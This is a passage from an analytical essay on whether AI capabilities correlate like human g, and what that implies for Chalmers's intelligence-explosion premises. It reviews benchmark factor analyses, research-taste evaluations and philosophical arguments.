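| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | 72% of the shared variance | 0.64 |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% | About 0.75 |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% | About 0.88 |
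| Broad human test batteries | Thousands of people | Varies | 40% to 50% | 0.45 to 0.50 |

"Shared variance" here means only the variance that all the factors in a model account for together, so percentages of shared variance are higher than the others. The last two AI correlations are estimates based on the variance explained.

### What pushes the correlations up

The most obvious influence on these correlations is when the models were released. Newer models are better at nearly everything, so any sample that covers several years will show a strong general factor. Suppose scores on a coding benchmark and a law benchmark are uncorrelated among models released in the same year, with a standard deviation of 5 points on each. If the average score on both rises from 40 to 60 to 80 over three years, the two benchmarks will correlate at 0.91 across models from all three years.

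Krakauer tried to remove the effect of release date from the five-benchmark data. For each benchmark he fitted a straight line of score against release date, then analysed how far each model lay above or below the line. Release date alone accounted for between 47% and 72% of the variance in each benchmark's scores. With it removed, the share of variance explained by the first component fell from 90% to 77%. All ten correlations between benchmarks stayed positive, with an average of 0.71. A straight line can't remove all the effect of time, because progress on some benchmarks slowed as scores approached the maximum, but a substantial general factor still seems to exist among models of the same age.

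Removing the trend over time is useful even though the premise is about growth, because the trend includes everything developers did to improve their models, and they worked on many abilities at once. Comparing models of the same age at least removes the part of the correlation that comes from industry-wide progress.

Model size, usually measured by the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), has a similar effect. Kearns analysed 4,395 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, Hugging Face's public ranking, on 19 tasks from a reasoning benchmark. The average correlation was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after Kearns controlled for size. Kearns concluded that the general factor is largely a stand-in for size and that treating it as an ability is a mistake.

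That conclusion goes too far. A correlation of 0.48 among models of equal size is about as high as the average in human test batteries. Kearns's other main evidence is that a standard factor model gave one factor with 72% of the shared variance, while a new factor model gave two large factors with 41% and 36%. The new factor model controlled for size, but it also rescaled the scores, stretching differences near the top and bottom of the range. When Kearns rescaled the scores without controlling for size, the two largest factors had 41% and 37%. So the rescaling seems to have split the general factor, with little effect from the control for size.

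Even if the general factor were only model size, it would give the premise some support. Size would then be like the battery in Jensen's analogy, a single resource that powers many abilities, and an AI system that learned to build larger networks would improve all of those abilities. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, analysed more than 4,000 models from the same leaderboard and found that the general factor rose with size much more consistently than any factor specific to one benchmark. But Ilić and Gignac found that size accounted for only about 25% of the variance in their general factor, with the steepest gains below ten billion parameters.

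Another problem is that many models on the leaderboard are near-copies, slightly altered versions of a few base models. Copying every model in a sample 100 times wouldn't change the correlations, but it would make them look far more precise than they are. Copying only the best and worst models would push the correlations towards 1. Hardy and colleagues call this pseudo-replication and allow for it in their estimates. Ilić and Gignac discarded 85% of their original 3,862 models, based on how similar the models' scores and names were. They got much the same results from less strict selections of 1,599 and 2,415 models, so near-copies probably didn't create their general factor. However, models with quite different names can still share a base model.

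Models also learn from much the same text. Almost all developers train on large parts of the internet, which contains law, medicine and mathematics together, so a developer that collects more or better text will tend to improve its models in all three. Developers know which benchmarks their customers and rivals look at, and can train for them. A well-funded laboratory can afford to do this for every well-known benchmark, while an amateur who modifies a small model can't. Some of the correlation between coding and medical scores may therefore reflect developers' budgets. In Hardy and colleagues' data, who contributed a model and where it came from accounted for about 9% of the variance in scores, compared with 4% for the model's architecture.

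The choice of tests also affects the correlations. Three of the scores that Ilić and Gignac used, for ethics and law, health, and miscellaneous knowledge, correlated at 0.98 or 0.99. All three came from MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark of academic and professional knowledge, so they shared a format and a style of question. A model that has trouble picking one of four letters will do badly on all of them. Half of the 12 tests also had more than 500 questions, far more than people could answer without tiring. The extra questions make the scores more reliable, which raises the correlations. Among the six shorter tests, the average correlation was 0.63. None of the 12 tests measured spatial ability, memory span or speed, which are all common in human test batteries.

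Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten AI models a less familiar kind of test, a version of Raven's matrices, which involves completing patterns. Scores on the picture version correlated at only 0.09 with the models' average on 11 standard benchmarks. With ten models, the confidence interval for that correlation runs from about −0.57 to 0.68, so the result doesn't prove that the abilities are unrelated. The picture-version scores correlated at 0.87 with scores on another set of visual puzzles, but only six models had taken both. A combined score for the picture and text versions of three psychological tests, including Raven's, correlated at 0.86 with the benchmark average.

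These effects make the figures of 66% to 90% poor estimates of how closely AI abilities are connected. But the general factor remained after each correction researchers made, and nobody has shown that it is only a sampling artifact.

### Whether the correlations weaken among abler models

The premise is about systems far more able than today's, so a general factor that faded as models improved would weaken the case for it. In people, the correlations between mental tests seem slightly weaker at high ability. Krakauer argues that something similar is happening in AI. He divided 22 models into four periods by release date and analysed four benchmarks in each: MMLU, school arithmetic problems (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH) and short programming tasks (HumanEval). His counts of benchmarks and correlations are sometimes inconsistent between passages, so each figure is best interpreted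 only in relation to the set of benchmarks it comes from.

| Release period | Models | Average correlation | Variance explained by first component | Typical figure if the benchmarks were unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% | About 70% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% | About 45% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% | About 50% |
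| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% | About 60% |

Krakauer's explanation is that developers first took the same approach, training ever larger networks on more text, and then began to specialise. Some later models, for example, reason at length before they answer.

The samples are much too small to establish this. The last column of the table gives a rough estimate of what chance alone would produce with that many models. With only four models, the first component would typically explain about 60% of the variance even if the benchmarks were unrelated, so the observed 64% is almost uninformative. Krakauer himself says that the data can't confirm a second factor in the last period. By then the best models were also close to full marks on most of these benchmarks, which lowers the correlations just as too many easy questions do in human tests.

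Krakauer puts more weight on a fall from 92% to 77% between the two middle periods, on the five-benchmark set that adds graduate-level science questions (GPQA). Each period has seven models, and in a sample that small the 95% confidence interval around a correlation of 0.9 runs from about 0.46 to 0.98, so a difference of this size could easily be due to chance.

He also reports trade-offs between benchmarks once the general factor has been removed. When he subtracted the first component from the five-benchmark scores, seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, and the average was −0.24. But an average very close to this would be expected even without any trade-off. The first component gives the five benchmarks nearly equal weight, so subtracting it is close to subtracting each model's own average. Each model's remaining scores must then add up to roughly zero, so a model that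 is above its average on one benchmark has to be below it on others. With k benchmarks, this alone makes the average correlation about −1/(k − 1), or −0.25 for five benchmarks. The individual pairs are more informative. Competition mathematics and graduate-level science still correlated at 0.59, while school arithmetic and graduate-level science correlated at −0.80, which suggests that hard reasoning problems have something in common beyond the general factor.

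José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues propose a metric of generality in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*. Under this metric, a system is general if it solves nearly every task up to some level of difficulty and almost none beyond it. A system that solves the same number of tasks, but fails some easy ones and solves some hard ones, is more specialised. They applied the metric to people, animals and AI systems, and rarely found that generality declined in the more capable groups. That is some evidence against a law of diminishing returns for machines. But the metric describes the profile of a single system, not a correlation across many, and the AI systems they tested predate today's language models.

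Kearns tested extrapolation more directly by hiding one of the 19 reasoning tasks at a time and estimating each model's abilities from the other 18. Kearns used the 80% of models with the lowest scores on the hidden task to learn how those abilities related to it, then predicted the scores of the top 20%. Averaged over all 19 tasks, the squared error (on the rescaled scores) was 0.86 for the weaker models and 1.16 for the stronger ones, but the results varied widely between tasks. On questions about a table of penguins, the error fell from 0.42 for the weaker models to 0.08 for the stronger ones. On questions about the order of events in time, it rose from 1.7 to 5.9. So even within one benchmark and over a modest range, the relationships between abilities in weaker models sometimes predict the strongest models' scores well and sometimes very badly.

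### Programming and experimental skill

The premise starts from design ability, so the correlations that involve programming and research matter more than the average correlation between benchmarks. Among Krakauer's six most important benchmarks, HumanEval correlated at only 0.04 with MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test. If programming and expert knowledge were really unrelated in AI models, the premise would be doubtful.

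But only nine models had scores on all six benchmarks. If the correlation comes from those nine, its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.64 to 0.69. Most models with an MMLU-Pro score are also fairly recent, and recent models get nearly all the HumanEval problems right, which leaves little variation to correlate with anything. On Krakauer's eight-benchmark set, which includes HumanEval but not MMLU-Pro, the lowest correlation between any two benchmarks was 0.42.

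The larger sample of Haznitrama and colleagues is better evidence. Their ten benchmarks appear to include three for programming, and all ten loaded above 0.76 on the general factor. A programming benchmark should therefore correlate at 0.58 or more with each of the others, by the product rule for a single factor. That is far higher than the estimates for human programmers, though it is subject to all the influences described above.

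Designing AI also takes skills that programming benchmarks don't measure, such as deciding which experiments are worth running. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures this skill separately, using eight open-ended tasks typical of advanced AI research. The model designs an experiment, a separate coding agent carries it out and reports the result, and the model draws conclusions and designs the next one. Every model uses the same coding agent, so differences in programming skill shouldn't affect the scores. The researchers recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each task, and used the best human attempt at each task as the standard.

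One measure of a model's skill is how much experimental computing it needs to reach an expert's result. A model that needs half as much as the expert has twice the expert's skill. By this measure, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best experts in October 2026, and the efficiency of the leading models had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

Unlike scores for g, this measure lets researchers compare ratios, as strict tracking requires, because one model can need half as much computing as another. The scale also continues above the human level. With similar scales for valued capacities, researchers could check whether any other capacity doubles when experimental skill doubles. They couldn't do this with percentage scores, because a model that scores 60% can never double its score.

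Jaffe and Sherburn tested 20 models released between 2023 and 2026 on TasteVal. The models' scores would almost certainly correlate strongly with, say, their medical knowledge, for the same reason as in the example of coding and law. A correlation among models released at about the same time would be more informative, but a sample of 20 includes few of those. TasteVal also gives every model a fixed problem, so it doesn't test the ability to pick interesting problems, which its makers consider part of research taste.

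### Gains across many fields

AI models improved in many fields in 2026, which looks like strong evidence for the premise. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reports that about 10,000 OpenAI agents took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (2026) describes lab tests in which proteins based on an AI model's designs showed signs of binding to all five chosen targets. According to Microsoft's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), the company's diagnostic system got 83% of very hard simulated cases right, compared with 36% for physicians. AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026) reports that AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest that no AI had won before.

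These abilities rose during the same period, but that doesn't show that improving one improved the others. If a school hires better teachers in every subject, marks in history and chemistry will both rise, even if learning history doesn't help anyone with chemistry. Developers worked to improve results in each of these fields. Microsoft, for instance, set up its system specifically to ask questions and order tests as a doctor would. Separating the two explanations requires experiments like those in which researchers trained models on mathematics alone.

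The protein result comes closest to the evidence required to support the premise. Specialised biology models usually design proteins, but OpenAI used general-purpose models that relied on reasoning and writing code. If skill at reasoning and coding is enough to design proteins, improving those skills should help in biology too. However, specialised models still helped supply sequences and choose candidates. The general-purpose models had also been trained on a great deal of biology, and the tests didn't compare them with models that were equally good at coding but lacked that training.

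A list of successes is also a biased sample. News outlets report when an AI wins a forecasting contest, but not when AI goes a year without getting better at mediating family disputes.

### Verifiable and open-ended work

All four successes were in fields where somebody can check the answer. A computer can verify a proof, a laboratory can test whether a protein binds, a simulated patient has a known diagnosis, and a forecast turns out right or wrong. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan argued in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026) that there is a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and don't think it will be of little use. But if they are right, the gap between the two kinds of task is widening within many subjects, and a model might write excellent code and still be poor at deciding what a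 company should build.

One example from AI design is judging research. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked AI models to choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. To get reliable answers, they had experienced researchers discuss their disagreements and kept only the judgements that the researchers felt strongly about, which left 92 pairs of proposals. They estimate that a human researcher would agree with the preferred answer 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5, then one of the strongest models, agreed 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. With 92 pairs, the margin of error is about ten points, so the model's performance was barely distinguishable from guessing.

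Within a few months of each other, TasteVal found a leading model more than twice as efficient as human experts at running experiments, and another study found a leading model clearly worse than human researchers at judging proposals. The two results aren't strictly comparable because the models and the kinds of research differed, but they suggest that design ability may consist of several skills that develop at different speeds. An experiment in TasteVal produces a score that the model can use to check its progress, whereas it may take years to find out whether a proposal was good.

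Improving one kind of judgement may not help much with others, either. In an online discussion of *TASTE*, someone who was apparently one of its makers wrote that it is unclear how far progress on one hard-to-verify research benchmark carries over to another. They suspected that models would already be much stronger if it carried over easily.

Factor analysis of standard benchmarks can't detect a gap between a model's ability on tasks with checkable answers and its ability on other tasks, because nearly every benchmark needs an answer key. Human intelligence tests have the same limitation. A general factor that explains 75% of the variance in ten benchmarks shows that a model's score on one checkable task predicts its scores on others. Those benchmarks can't show whether the score also predicts good judgement about a peace proposal.

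Two abilities can correlate even while the gap between them widens, though. Suppose a model's score for open-ended work rises by one point whenever its score for verifiable work rises by five. The gap grows steadily, but the two scores correlate perfectly, and enough progress on verifiable tasks would guarantee any level of open-ended skill. The gap that Kapoor and colleagues describe is therefore stronger evidence against strict tracking than against loose tracking, unless open-ended performance stops improving.

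### Traits that do not follow the general factor

Some traits that people want in AI systems barely correlate with general ability. Richard Ren and colleagues showed this in *Safetywashing* (2024) by checking how closely AI safety benchmarks correlated with general capability, which they measured as the first principal component of models' scores on standard benchmarks. Other safety benchmarks, including tests of whether a model knows common moral judgements and whether it avoids popular misconceptions, correlated so strongly that they were little more than further tests of capability. The title refers to the risk that a developer could present ordinary progress in capability as progress in safety.

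Other traits did not improve in step with capability. More capable models weren't reliably less biased about social groups, better at resisting users who tried to trick them into breaking their rules, or more accurate in how confident they were. They did have more knowledge that could help someone build dangerous weapons, so the premise that capacities rise together held for this potentially harmful one.

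The difference between moral knowledge and moral behavior explains part of this pattern. A model can learn history and what most people consider wrong from the same text, so its moral knowledge should grow along with its other knowledge. Whether it acts on that knowledge depends more on how its developers train it afterwards.

More recently, Hardy and colleagues found a similar division when they separated models' performance on each of six benchmarks into a part that reflects the general factor and a part specific to that benchmark. For knowledge questions, even the specific part grew with the size of the model. For following instructions, the specific part didn't grow with size but depended heavily on how developers had tuned the model after its initial training. A larger model may still follow instructions better because it understands them better, which is the part that comes from the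 general factor, but the rest of its ability to follow them has to come from training aimed at that skill.

That training may also weaken some abilities. In the same study, some tuning methods that improved the ability specific to following instructions were associated with lower scores for the ability specific to MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning about long stories such as murder mysteries. Hardy and colleagues suggest a possible trade-off between the two, but the estimated effect on story reasoning was unstable across sets of test questions. They also compared existing models rather than training their own, so developers who tuned their models heavily may have differed from others in ways besides tuning.

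These results are a more serious problem for premise 2 than a low correlation between two skills would be. Premise 2 can still be true if the correlation is weak, but if a trait depends mainly on what developers chose to train, even great design ability doesn't guarantee it. A system that designs its own successors could give them such traits, but only if it, or the people directing it, decided to.

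## Whether human correlations carry over to minds with a different design

Studies of existing AI models can't tell us how abilities will be related in future systems, particularly those that AI systems design. Someone who uses g to fill this gap is reasoning by analogy:

1. Mental abilities correlate positively across people.
2. AI systems resemble people in whatever produces these correlations.
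3. Therefore, the abilities of AI systems will correlate positively too.

The first claim has good support, at least for the abilities that tests measure. The second, the resemblance claim, is much more doubtful. If it is false, g is no evidence that AI abilities will rise together, though they might still do so for reasons unrelated to people.

### Testing the resemblance claim

Psychologists disagree about what produces the human correlations, so we have to check the resemblance claim against each explanation. If a single resource lies behind all human abilities, the size of a large language model's network might play the same role, though the speed of nerve signals, one candidate for that resource, has no obvious counterpart. The sampling theory allows some resemblance, because a network uses many of the same parameters for law as for programming. Mutualism does too, because the network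 learns many subjects together, and progress in one may help with another.

Of the theories of g, process overlap theory gives the least reason to expect human correlations to carry over to language models, because they don't share the narrow working memory that limits people. A language model can refer back to hundreds of pages. It has limits of its own, but we have no reason to expect them to affect the same tasks.

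Even if an AI system broadly resembles a human mind, the resemblance may not extend to the pairs of abilities we care about. Under sampling theory, for example, people might use many of the same mental parts to plan an experiment and to guess a rival's next move, while a network uses separate ones. Researchers could find this out only by studying the network, and then they would no longer need the human data. Human correlations would be most useful when we know little about how an AI system works, but we would then also have the least reason to believe that it resembles a human mind.

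The philosophers Serpico and Frixione (2018), in *Can the g Factor Play a Role in Artificial General Intelligence Research?*, distinguish AI systems that copy only human behaviour from those that also copy the mechanisms behind it. Only the second kind would inherit the cause of g, if g has one. But g is a statistic that describes a population, so an engineer can't build it into a machine, and many neuroscientists doubt that the brain contains a single mechanism to copy. Serpico and Frixione conclude that AI researchers can't safely rely on g.

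They also suggest that building one general-purpose mechanism into an AI system may be the wrong strategy, because human intelligence seems to emerge from several distinct processes. This advice is less convincing, because if the presence of a general mechanism in the brain would tell us little about machines, its absence would also tell us little. Language models learn many subjects by one general method, whether or not people do.

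The resemblance claim doesn't have to be certain for g to count as evidence. *General intelligence*, a wiki article first published on Arbital, accepts that g is evidence of a sort for a broadly applicable human ability, because without such an ability there would probably be no IQ either. How much g should change our minds about other designs depends on how likely the human correlations would have been anyway. Suppose someone gives even odds to the hypothesis that minds of most designs have correlated abilities. They think the chance of finding a positive manifold in people was 90% if the hypothesis is true and 60% if it is false, since human genes or schooling could also have produced one. Finding it should then raise their confidence only from 50% to 60%. These numbers are invented, but the second figure is high because there are several good explanations specific to people.

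### Strange abilities and correlated abilities

Other philosophers argue that AI systems will have a very different pattern of strengths and weaknesses from ours. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) expect AI to be superhuman at some tasks and worse than people at others, and to make surprising mistakes even at the tasks it does best. AI systems don't share our architecture, evolutionary history or needs, so their failures needn't look like ours.

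An image classifier, for example, may mistake one object for another after a change to the picture that people can't see. Some critics conclude that the classifier never understood anything. Chilson and Schwitzgebel disagree, citing research in which such networks responded consistently to real features of the image that people don't notice. People have blind spots too, such as optical illusions, and we don't usually take these as proof that we lack general intelligence.

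Chilson and Schwitzgebel define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. The possible goals and environments are vast in number, and there is no correct way to weight them, so two equally reasonable formulas could give the same system very different scores. IQ tests don't solve this problem, because at best they measure skills that correlate with a certain kind of ability in humans. A high score on a single type of test therefore doesn't justify assuming that an AI system has broad ability.

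This is good advice for anyone inferring a machine's level in one ability from its level in another. But abilities can correlate strongly even when the pattern of strengths is odd. Suppose three AI models score 40, 50 and 60 points above the human average in arithmetic, and 60, 50 and 40 points below it in interpreting visual scenes. Each model is very strange by human standards, yet the two abilities correlate perfectly across the three. Chilson and Schwitzgebel also say intellectual skills correlate poorly between species and to some extent within them. This claim is hard to reconcile with the human test data or with the high correlations researchers have found across primates.

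Their view is a bigger problem for premise 2 if some of the machines' weaknesses never go away. They expect people to keep some advantages over machines for as long as the two have different architectures. If one of those advantages were in strategy, a machine's design ability might grow indefinitely without bringing great strategic ability. But their examples are weaknesses of present systems, and don't show which ones will last.

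The psychologist Steven Pinker considers g "completely irrelevant to AI, AI scaling, and AI safety". He was replying to the writer Sarah Constantin, who pointed out in 2022 that Pinker defends g as a measure of differences between people, and asked why it shouldn't still be meaningful well above the human maximum. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson published the reply in *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*. Pinker thinks g probably reflects how well a person's nervous system works overall, and he compares it to a magazine's overall rating of cars. Cars with more powerful engines may also tend to have better sound systems, he argues, but that correlation doesn't explain how engines work.

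Expensive cars presumably have better parts of every kind, so the quality of a car's engine predicts the quality of its sound system. But fitting a bigger engine doesn't improve the sound system. Similarly, making an AI system better at programming may not improve its other abilities.

Pinker also notes that a few lines of code can recall strings of digits far better than any person. In people, digit span correlates with g, so someone with an exceptional score probably has a good vocabulary as well, but the program has no vocabulary. Human correlations therefore don't hold across all possible systems, though they could still hold across some narrower class.

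Pinker also argued that AI's successes had come from engineering aimed at particular problems. That argument is less persuasive than it was in 2022, because general-purpose models have since done well in fields as different as mathematics and protein design. Their success doesn't support the argument from g, however, because nobody used g to build or predict those models.

Aaronson replied with a story about a nineteenth-century sceptic who is told that a future device will play music, store books, send messages and do difficult calculations. The sceptic asks why anyone would expect one machine to have such different abilities. The sceptic would have been wrong, but computers acquired these abilities because people wrote a separate program for each, and a better music player didn't improve the calculator. The story shows that one machine can do many unrelated things, but not that its abilities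 will improve together.

### Rejecting g while expecting broad ability

Someone who thinks g is irrelevant to AI may still expect machines to become good at nearly everything. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2006) holds both views in a chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks* (published in 2008). He compares human differences in g to differences of a few millimetres in height among giants. He is interested in the capacity that took us to the Moon, which all humans share and other species lack.

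He gives an evolutionary argument for distinguishing the two. Suppose a complex mental ability requires ten genes, and each is present in half the population. If people inherit the genes independently, only one person in 1,024 has all ten, so the ability gives hardly anyone an advantage. Natural selection can therefore build complex machinery only out of parts that nearly everyone already has. Whatever lets people plan, talk and do science must be the same in everyone, apart from small variations.

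If this is right, factor analysis can't detect the source of our general ability, because correlations depend on differences between people. *general intelligence* makes the same point about flight. The first person to build an aeroplane needed to know how birds stay up, and a "Fly-Q" that ranked individual pigeons by speed and turning radius wouldn't have helped.

Yudkowsky thinks that people underestimate AI when they confuse g with general intelligence. They imagine a system that is brilliant at chess and mathematics but no better than a shy professor at persuasion or politics. He argues that persuasion and politics also depend on the brain, and that humans are far better at both than chimpanzees. On his scale, the gap between the least and most able person is tiny compared with the gap between an amoeba and a human. He therefore expects AI to surpass us in social and strategic ability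 as well as in mathematics.

Comparisons between species support the claim that AI capacities will rise together better than g does. But another of Yudkowsky's arguments makes those comparisons harder to rely on. He asks readers to imagine a map of all possible minds, with humans in a tiny circle inside a slightly larger circle for all biological life. Two AI designs might differ more from each other than a person does from a petunia. In Edge's *Is Superintelligence Impossible?*, Chalmers similarly puts the hundred billion or so humans who have ever lived in "the tiniest corner" of the space of possible minds.

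Chimpanzees and humans occupy the same small part of the range of possible minds, or nearly the same part. If minds vary too widely for us to generalise from people to AI, it is also risky to generalise to AI from the difference between chimpanzees and people.

### What could carry over

The best reasons to expect some carry-over concern the tasks, the training and the way AI systems learn.

Two tasks may require the same work from any mind that attempts them. *general intelligence* gives the example of an AI that can drive blue cars but not red ones, which would be hard to build because both kinds of driving require the same skills. Design ability and strategy might be related in a similar way, though less closely, since both involve predicting the results of an action and choosing between long plans. If so, the connection comes from the tasks and would also hold for minds with a different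 design.

The article also argues that we underestimate such connections. An ancient Greek would have seen little in common between steering a ship and working at an anvil. People who know some neuroscience can see that both require controlling movements and correcting errors along the way. Learning more about the brain will presumably reveal more overlap between tasks, so we should already assume there is more than we can see.

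That argument is reasonable, but abilities have sometimes turned out to be less connected in AI than people expected. As the article acknowledges, some people thought that playing Go at a superhuman level would require general AI, but programmers found a specialised method. Two tasks that share most of their parts when people do them may share very few when a machine does, so we can't tell from the human case alone how closely design ability and strategy are connected in AI.

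Training on human writing also links AI systems to people. Books and websites record how people have approached problems in law, engineering, war and friendship, and a model that learns to predict this text has to learn something about each subject. This helps explain why language models have such broad abilities. It is weaker evidence about how those abilities will grow beyond the human level, because no human text shows superhuman strategy.

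A general learning method might have a more lasting effect. If a method learned faster from any kind of data, later systems that used it could improve at everything they study. *Machine Super Intelligence* (Legg, 2008) defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. It examines an extreme case, AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by Marcus Hutter that uses a single method to learn to act optimally in many kinds of environment. Nobody can build AIXI because it needs infinite computing power, and Legg also proves that agents we could build face basic limits on how general and powerful they can be. AIXI is evidence that one method can in principle serve many purposes, but not that a practical system can be excellent at all of them.

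Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, turned this definition into a measure meant for any machine:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ).

Here V(π, μ) is agent π's expected performance in environment μ, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment, so simpler environments get more weight. The sum runs over all computable environments.

In a small version of Legg and Hutter's measure, an agent's total is the weighted sum of its scores in three environments, with weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. An agent that scores 1, 1 and 0 has a total of 0.75, and so does an agent that scores 0.9, 0.8 and 0.8, so we can't tell from that total whether an agent is useless in the third environment. Totals near the maximum of 0.875 are more informative. An agent with 0.865 has lost only 0.01 of the weighted total, so it must score at least 0.92 in the third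 environment. Nearly perfect general intelligence, in this sense, guarantees high ability in every environment with a substantial weight, but the guarantee comes from how the measure is defined. Design ability is much narrower, and a system can have a great deal of it without coming close to the maximum.

Legg and Hutter's measure also avoids tests made for people. This is relevant to Dennett's complaint in *The mystery of David Chalmers* (2012) that human measures of intelligence are too human-centred. Chalmers replied that we care about human-centred abilities anyway, and that the argument might also succeed with a less human-centred measure that humans hadn't devised.

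Legg points out that people once saw memory and calculation as hallmarks of intelligence, though both are trivial for a computer. Repeating digits is a useful test for people because their memory is so limited, but we learn almost nothing about a machine by giving it the same test. If a test measures different things in people and machines, the human correlations that support g have no clear meaning for machines where they involve that test, even if the machines' scores also correlate.

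### Correlations within one type of system

Chalmers accepts that human correlations may not hold in artificial systems, and he weakens premise 2 in two ways to allow for this. One is to restrict it to a type of system we could build, such as systems with a particular architecture. Then only in systems of that type does design ability need to bring the valued capacity. The digit-recalling program is no longer a counterexample, because we can choose a type that excludes it.

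The restriction also applies to premise 1. To keep the loop going, each system must be able to build a better designer of the same type, so a narrower type makes premise 2 easier to satisfy but premise 1 harder. In the extreme case, we could define the type as "systems whose strategic ability is at least equal to their design ability". Premise 2 would then be true by definition, but each system would have to know how to improve its successor's strategic ability as well as its design ability, which is the problem premise 2 was supposed to solve.

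A type is therefore useful only if we can describe it without mentioning the valued capacity, and then investigate it. g would be better evidence about brain emulations, which are detailed computer simulations of individual brains, than about any other type. If engineers accurately emulated a thousand people, the emulations' abilities would correlate just as those people's abilities do.

Emulations are poorly suited to an intelligence explosion, which weakens the argument. Chalmers notes that beyond a certain level of accuracy, emulating a brain more accurately doesn't make it more intelligent. Running it faster would let it do more science and more planning in a day, but it still might not solve problems that are too hard for any human. To go further, engineers would have to alter the emulated brains. We can't infer from human correlations what would happen then, because the people sampled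 had brains that nobody had deliberately redesigned. Chalmers expects emulations mainly to help researchers find other routes to more intelligent systems, and those systems would probably be of a different type.

Large neural networks trained on human text are a more realistic candidate. We would need evidence that design ability and the valued capacity rise together in models of this kind, that they still do when developers set out to improve only design ability, and that they continue to as the models surpass people. Studies of AI models provide some evidence on the first point and mixed evidence on the second, but g provides no evidence on any of the three.

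A designer may also have good reasons to abandon a balanced architecture. Suppose design ability improves by 5% per generation if designers keep to a balanced architecture, and by 10% if they use any architecture that works. After 49 generations, design ability has grown 11-fold in the balanced line and 107-fold in the other. A developer who cared only about AI research would choose the faster line, even if its systems were poor at everything else. Chalmers's argument is about what systems have the capacity to create, so the existence of a balanced architecture may be enough for it. To predict what will happen, we would also need to know whether anyone would stick to that architecture.

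### Building an ability one doesn't have

Chalmers's other way of weakening premise 2 is to require design ability to track H′, the ability to create systems with a valued capacity H, instead of H itself. H might then appear in the main line of ever better designers, or in what Chalmers calls offshoots, which are systems that one of the designers builds for some other purpose.

People have already built machines that outperform them at particular tasks. The programmers of Deep Blue, the computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, couldn't have beaten him themselves. If people with more design ability tend to build better chess machines, it hardly matters whether they also tend to be good at chess.

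Human g is almost irrelevant to H′, because the human correlations relate two abilities in the same person, while H′ connects a designer's skill with the abilities of what it builds. Even if programming and strategy were uncorrelated in people, the best programmers might still be the ones most able to build a superhuman strategist, and a strong correlation wouldn't show that they could.

Suppose an AI system is an outstanding programmer but has poor strategic judgement. When governments ask it about border disputes, it often mistakes a bluff for a real threat. If it tries to build a second system with excellent judgement, its programming skill will help it write the code, run experiments and fix mistakes, but it could still fail in several ways.

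An AI that is good at programming might not know what to aim for in other tasks. The rules of chess define winning, but good judgement in a border dispute might mean gaining territory, avoiding war or keeping allies. If the AI chose the wrong goal, it could pursue it very efficiently. It could ask people what they want, but they may disagree or find it hard to explain how they would weigh these goals.

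The programmer might also lack data. A chess program can play millions of games against itself, and the rules determine who won each one. There have been far fewer border disputes, and nobody knows how they would have ended if the governments had acted differently. The programmer could simulate as many disputes as it liked, but the simulations would be unreliable because it lacks an understanding of how governments behave.

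Finally, the programmer has to recognise success. Suppose it builds many candidate systems and keeps the one with the best score on a test, where true judgement and test scores are both normally distributed. The table shows how far above average the winner's true judgement would be, in standard deviations.

| Correlation between test score and true judgement | Best of 1,000 candidates | Best of 1,000,000 candidates |
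|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 2.9 | 4.4 |

Better programming might let the system build a thousand times as many candidates. With a poor test, this raises the winner's judgement only from 1.0 to 1.5. Improving the test from 0.3 to 0.9 raises the winner's judgement from 1.0 to 2.9 without extra candidates. The programmer would need several billion trillion candidates to get the same result with the poor test. The real situation could be worse, because some candidates might score well on the test but be bad at strategy.

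The programmer has ways round these problems. It could pay experienced diplomats to judge the candidates, which might work as long as people can still recognise good advice at that level. It could look for a better test, since research skill is part of design ability. Or it could build a system with a more general ability to learn and let it study the subject. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* asks whether a generalist might perform much worse than specialists. Its possible answers include a network of specialists that together act as a generalist, and a system that is very good at programming specific sub-programs. The programmer could take either approach, but it would still need to find out whether each specialist worked.

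An AI that is a great programmer but a poor strategist might not have to remain a poor strategist. *General intelligence* suggests that such an AI could add specialised abilities to itself much more easily than people can, because human brains can't grow new areas on demand. Its other abilities could then rise quickly even if the tasks had little in common. This would not depend on the human correlations or on any similarity between human and artificial minds.

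However, even with H′, we sometimes still have to ask about H, which is whether design ability and strategic ability go together in one system. If nobody else can judge the candidate strategists, the programmer has to choose between them using its own poor strategic judgement. How well it can build a strategist then depends partly on how good a strategist it already is.

Researchers could study H′ directly by giving AI models of different design ability the same data and computing power, asking each to train small systems for several purposes, and scoring the results. If the better designers built better systems for every purpose, including those with no quick test of success, that would support Chalmers's weakened premise far more than any correlation among people. Scoring would be the hard part, because the researchers would also need a reliable measure of judgement.
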